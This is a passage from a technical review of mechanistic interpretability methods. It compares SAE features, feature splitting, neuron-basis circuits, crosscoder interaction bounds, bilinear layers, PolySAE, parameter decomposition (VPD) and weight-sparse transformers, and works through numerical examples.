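A feature can be easy to interpret without reflecting anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. In the larger models, an automatic test rated features from the random copies about as interpretable as features from the trained models. The random copies have learned nothing, so their interpretable features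 must come from the text and the architecture. However, features from the random copies mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens in every layer, while those from the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

Connections between features may be a better sign of learned computation than feature labels, because the connections in Jacobian SAEs were much sparser for a trained model than for one with random weights.

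### When one feature splits into many

The number of features in a dictionary also changes the graph. As dictionaries grow, a general feature tends to split into several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each "say during" feature they found was active on only some. These features became less general as the CLT grew.

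Splitting makes a shared connection look like several rare ones. Suppose a general "say during" feature raises the output by 0.9 on all twelve prompts, but the CLT has split it into three features, each active on a different four prompts. Averaged over all twelve, each feature has an effect of 0.3. If a researcher keeps only features with an average effect above 0.5, all three disappear from the graph, although the mechanism is present on every prompt. Across graphs of single prompts, the same mechanism appears as three different nodes.

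Grouping the three features into a supernode fixes the graph for one prompt, but it is slow and makes prompts harder to compare, because different members of the group are active each time. A smaller CLT would split its features less but would also reconstruct less of the model's computation. Other researchers have proposed nested dictionaries that contain both general and specific features.

A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some examples because more specific features cover them. A dictionary may contain a feature for US cities that is inactive for New York and Los Angeles because those cities have their own features. The graph for a prompt about New York would then have no node for US cities, and any connection that runs through that node in a prompt about Chicago would have to run through a different feature.

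## Can the nonlinear operations be made part of the explanation?

Better features would not by themselves explain the nonlinear operations between them. Li's margin graph reapplies the activation rule after a change, and some attention methods explain how attention patterns form. Four other approaches build the explanation from different components, so that it keeps more of the network's own nonlinear steps.

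| Approach | Parts of the explanation | What happens to the nonlinear operations | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons as nodes | The network's own MLP neurons | Each node keeps its real activation function | Too many nodes to read |
| Interaction terms | Features and combinations of features | Extra terms describe how features combine in an MLP | The number of combinations |
| Parameter decomposition | Simple pieces of the weight matrices | All of them run as normal, but remain unexplained | Hard to train; tested on a small model |
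| Weight-sparse training | Neurons and the few weights between them | A person can follow them in simple circuits | A less capable network |

### Neurons as nodes

An MLP neuron has a known activation function and writes to one fixed direction, so a graph of neurons needs no substitute for the MLP sublayer and no error nodes. The usual objection is that such graphs are too large. Marks and colleagues, for example, needed far more neurons than features to explain subject-verb agreement.

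In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues argue that much of this gap came from which numbers were compared. Earlier comparisons used the entries of the MLP sublayer's output vector, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the numbers between the two matrices, where the activation function acts, made the circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller.

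The rest of the gap came from the scoring method. Integrated gradients took ten backward passes, while RelP, the researchers' alternative, took one. RelP holds attention patterns, normalization divisors and part of the activation function fixed. A neuron in Llama applies SiLU, which multiplies its input x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1 that rises with x. RelP treats σ(x) as a constant. The neuron then multiplies the result by a second number, computed from the same vector as x. If these two factors are 2 and 3, multiplying each by the product's rate of change with respect to it credits both with the whole product of 6, so RelP halves the rates and credits each with 3.

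With both changes, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb. About 200 reproduced its preference almost perfectly, and removing those neurons eliminated the preference. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller. The tests used the original model with every nonlinear operation working, so freezing operations affected only which neurons the researchers selected.

The edge weights can still give wrong predictions when the input changes. At x = 2, SiLU gives 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. If x falls to −2 and the factor 0.88 stays frozen, the prediction is −1.76, but the true value is −0.24. A reader can calculate the true value from the known activation function, but not from the edge weight alone.

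The graphs also remain large. A graph with edges as well as neurons needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method found 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 by hand. Changing the strength of just one of these switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

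Ameisen and colleagues found in 2025 that transcoders did better than thresholded neurons, where all weakly active neurons are set to zero. Arora and colleagues object that this test did not apply the same tracing method to neurons as to transcoder features. How active a neuron is may not show how much it affects the answer. The 2025 result is therefore evidence against choosing neurons by their activity, but it does not settle whether neurons are worse nodes than transcoder features.

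### Can people read the neurons?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons can be understood without an SAE. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

Cammarata's working hypothesis is that many neurons look polysemantic because they extend their meaning step by step during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The percentages in the essay depend on how many weak activations a researcher counts and on what qualifies as one job.

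*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, looks at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" on two prompts that have little in common: one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so an explanation of even one fact may need a long list of them.

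Researchers disagree about how long the list gets for ordinary text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero, the prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a judge model also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier.

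*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on LessWrong, allowed each of 23 models the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within each family of ordinary models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. The 92.2% figure also left out an expert that is always on. When that expert is counted, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule.

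These totals are for predicting text of all kinds, and a circuit for one narrow task can be far smaller, as the verb example shows. But even if Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, a complete account of how a large model predicts one token would include far more neurons than a person could examine.

### Measuring how features interact

Another approach keeps the features and measures how much of an MLP's computation depends on combinations of them. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) does this for crosscoders, which resemble SAEs but use one set of features to reconstruct activations at many layers. The paper starts from the idea of a compact proof. Running a network on every input can prove how well it performs, but someone who understands the network should be able to prove something similar with less computation.

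Let pⱼ be the amount that feature j contributes to a neuron's input. It equals the feature's strength times the dot product of its decoder vector with the neuron's input weights. Leaving out the offset, the neuron computes ReLU(p₁ + p₂ + …). A short proof would consider only one feature per neuron, so the researchers keep the contribution with the largest absolute value, p_max. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, so the error from ignoring the other features has a limit:

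|ReLU(p₁ + p₂ + …) − ReLU(p_max)| ≤ sum of |pⱼ| over the other features

Multiplying by the length of the neuron's output vector gives the largest possible effect on the MLP's output. Apart from a normalizing constant, the interaction between feature j and the dominant feature at that neuron is then

interaction = |pⱼ| × length of the neuron's output vector

Suppose three features contribute 3, −1 and 0.5, and the output vector has length 2. The neuron's true value is 2.5, and the dominant feature alone gives 3, so the actual error in the output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The interactions are 2 and 1, so the limit on the error is 3.

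The measure can find an interaction even when the features' effects simply add up. If two features contribute 3 and 2, the ReLU gives 5, the sum of what each would give alone, but the measure still counts the 2 as interaction. It therefore shows how much a neuron's input is shared among features, not how much one feature changes another's effect. However, the researchers got similar results from removal experiments based on Shapley–Taylor indices, a standard measure of interaction that takes exponentially more computation.

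They tested the measure on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. On average, the dominant feature supplied 30% of the total absolute input to a neuron. In the second layer, they then kept only the dominant feature at each neuron on each token and measured the loss recovered. Zeroing the layer raises the model's loss, and the loss recovered is the share of that increase that the reconstruction removes. Keeping only the dominant features retained 10% of the loss recovered with all the features, so most of what the crosscoder captured in this layer was lost.

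The researchers trained a crosscoder to rely less on combinations of features by penalizing all contributions to a neuron except the largest. With a moderate penalty, the dominant feature alone retained 63% of the loss recovered. Across the model, they could raise the dominant feature's share of the input from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 92% with an increase of 25%. Reconstruction error understates the damage from stronger penalties. One that raised the share to 80% halved the loss recovered by the full set of features in the second layer.

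The proof works for a single MLP layer but gives no useful guarantee for the whole model. If a layer can magnify an incoming error by at most a factor K, then

error limit after the layer = K × error limit before it + new error

With K = 3 and a new error of 0.1 in each layer, the limit grows from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 over four layers. Actual errors may be much smaller, but the limit has to hold in the worst case. The formula for interactions also covers only MLP neurons, not attention.

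### Layers with exact interactions

The interactions become exact if the network multiplies numbers instead of applying a ReLU. Each neuron in a bilinear layer takes two weighted sums of its input, w · x and v · x, and multiplies them. If x is a sum of features with strengths fᵢ and decoder vectors dᵢ, the neuron's output is

(w · x)(v · x) = sum over all pairs of fᵢ × fⱼ × (w · dᵢ)(v · dⱼ)

The last two factors come from the weights, so they are the same on every input. A table of these constants therefore describes everything the neuron does with the features, and there is no threshold to check.

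Exclusive-or, which took two ReLU neurons in the earlier example, takes only one here. If both weighted sums equal a − b, the output is

(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab

The output is 1 when exactly one of a and b is on and 0 otherwise, because each feature contributes 1 on its own and the pair contributes −2. With ReLU neurons, the edge from b changed sign depending on a, and a graph of one prompt could not show this. The bilinear table contains the reason for the change, which is the pair's contribution of −2.

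*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) credits Pearce and colleagues with using bilinear MLPs in this way to interpret a network from its weights. The method needs a network built with these layers. Llama's neurons are close to bilinear, since they also multiply two weighted sums, but they pass one of the sums through SiLU first.

Explanations of bilinear layers are also long, because a thousand features form about 500,000 pairs. Two layers in a row produce products of up to four features, and three produce products of up to eight. The table of pairs still leaves out normalization and the attention softmax.

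Koromilas and colleagues put the multiplication in the SAE instead, so their method works with existing models. The decoder of their PolySAE adds terms for pairs and triples of features to the usual weighted sum. An ordinary SAE must either give "Starbucks" its own feature or represent it as "star" plus "coffee", which would look the same as the two words occurring together. PolySAE can add a separate direction when both features are active.

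For GPT-2 small, PolySAE's extra terms increased the number of parameters by about 3%. Across four language models, classifiers using PolySAE features scored about 8% higher on average than those using ordinary SAE features, and reconstruction error was similar. The strength of an interaction had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the features occurred together, so the terms capture more than common word pairs. But they describe how features combine within one activation vector, not which neurons or attention heads combined them.

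### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up the network's weights instead of its activity. Bushnaq and colleagues, whose tests of transcoders appeared earlier, developed a version called VPD. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and a small remainder:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece reads from one direction, V, and writes to one direction, U. The pieces can outnumber the matrix's rows or columns, so they can handle superposition.

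A separate neural network estimates how important each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. During training, VPD scales the pieces down and penalizes changes in the model's predictions. A piece with an importance of 1 must stay at full strength, while a piece with an importance of 0 may take any strength from 0 to 1. Other penalties keep the number of important pieces small.

Removing all the pieces labeled unimportant together would be too weak a test. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, although each has a large effect. VPD tests random combinations of strengths for the pieces, and also searches for the combinations that change the output most. If removing only one of the two pieces changes the answer, both count as important.

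The network runs its own activation functions, normalization and attention throughout, so the method freezes nothing and adds no new activation rule. The method also applies to attention matrices, including computations spread over several heads. One of the researchers says in *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, a LessWrong discussion of the work, that two pieces, one in a query matrix and one in a key matrix, capture a layer's general tendency to attend to the previous token.

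Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out its embeddings. About 10,000 pieces were in use overall, and an average of 205 were important at each token. The table shows how well the model predicted text without the remainder Δ. The last column gives the fraction of its training at which the original model reached the same loss.

| Pieces in use | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
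|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The pieces add up to nearly the whole model, but the ones marked as important on a given token leave out a good deal. A search for damaging combinations of the other pieces produced a KL divergence from the original model of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160 steps, compared with 67 for a model with all its weight matrices set to zero. Some pieces marked as unimportant can therefore do great harm in the wrong combination. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable, and that how much resistance a faithful decomposition should have is an open question.

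VPD gave better predictions than transcoders for the same number of active parts when each method used its usual training objectives. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and tested all the methods on the same objectives, although VPD's results depended less on the training objective.

VPD tells pieces apart by when they matter, so it has trouble separating circuits that are active on every token. Bushnaq and colleagues also saw signs that some pieces combined two unrelated jobs, one for positive and one for negative inputs. The method leaves the nonlinear operations in place without explaining them. Several pieces of an MLP's first matrix can feed the same neuron, whose activation function acts on their sum, so the effects of the pieces do not simply add up. The network used to determine which pieces are important is also unexplained.

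Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, cites the small number of MLP pieces found by VPD as one reason to think that MLP neurons are not in superposition. The model has 12,288 MLP neurons, which is more than all its active pieces, including those in attention. This is indirect evidence from one small model, and VPD's training favors having few important pieces.

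### Training networks with few weights

The remaining approach changes the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

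They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a set level of accuracy with every other node fixed at its average value. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as those from an ordinary model with a similar prediction loss. Removing a circuit's few nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task.

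The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another has a positive output for a double mark and a negative output for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where that output determines which closing mark the model chooses. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so 32 of them are not used for this task.

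A circuit for closing lists goes further, because it explains what the softmax does. The model has to write one closing bracket for a flat list and two for a list inside another list. It does this in two steps:

- One attention head spreads its attention evenly over the text and averages a signal that is present only at opening brackets. The result is higher inside a nested list.
- A later head compares this average with a fixed alternative, a position that it attends to by default. If the alternative has a score of 10 and the bracket signal produces a score of 5, the softmax gives the signal a weight of less than 0.01. If the score is 15, the weight is over 0.99. The softmax thus works as a threshold.

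This explanation predicts that the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues found that the model does make this mistake. Ordinary models of similar ability make it too. An attribution graph with frozen attention would not have revealed the problem, because it treats the weight on each bracket as a constant, although the weight shrinks as the list grows.

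These are probably the most complete explanations of nonlinear steps that any of the four approaches has produced for a language model, but they cover very simple behavior. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, then interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each.

Making the weights sparse greatly reduces a model's capability. At a fixed total size, sparser weights give smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has both smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe their sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

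They also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one. They trained the two models' activations to correspond at every layer through small networks called bridges, so that a computation can start in one model and continue in the other. The results are preliminary. The method also brings back the problem of faithfulness, since the sparse model might reach the same activations by different steps.

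A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) therefore looks for an explanation of each weight that holds across tasks. It finds one for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary models such as Pythia-70M.
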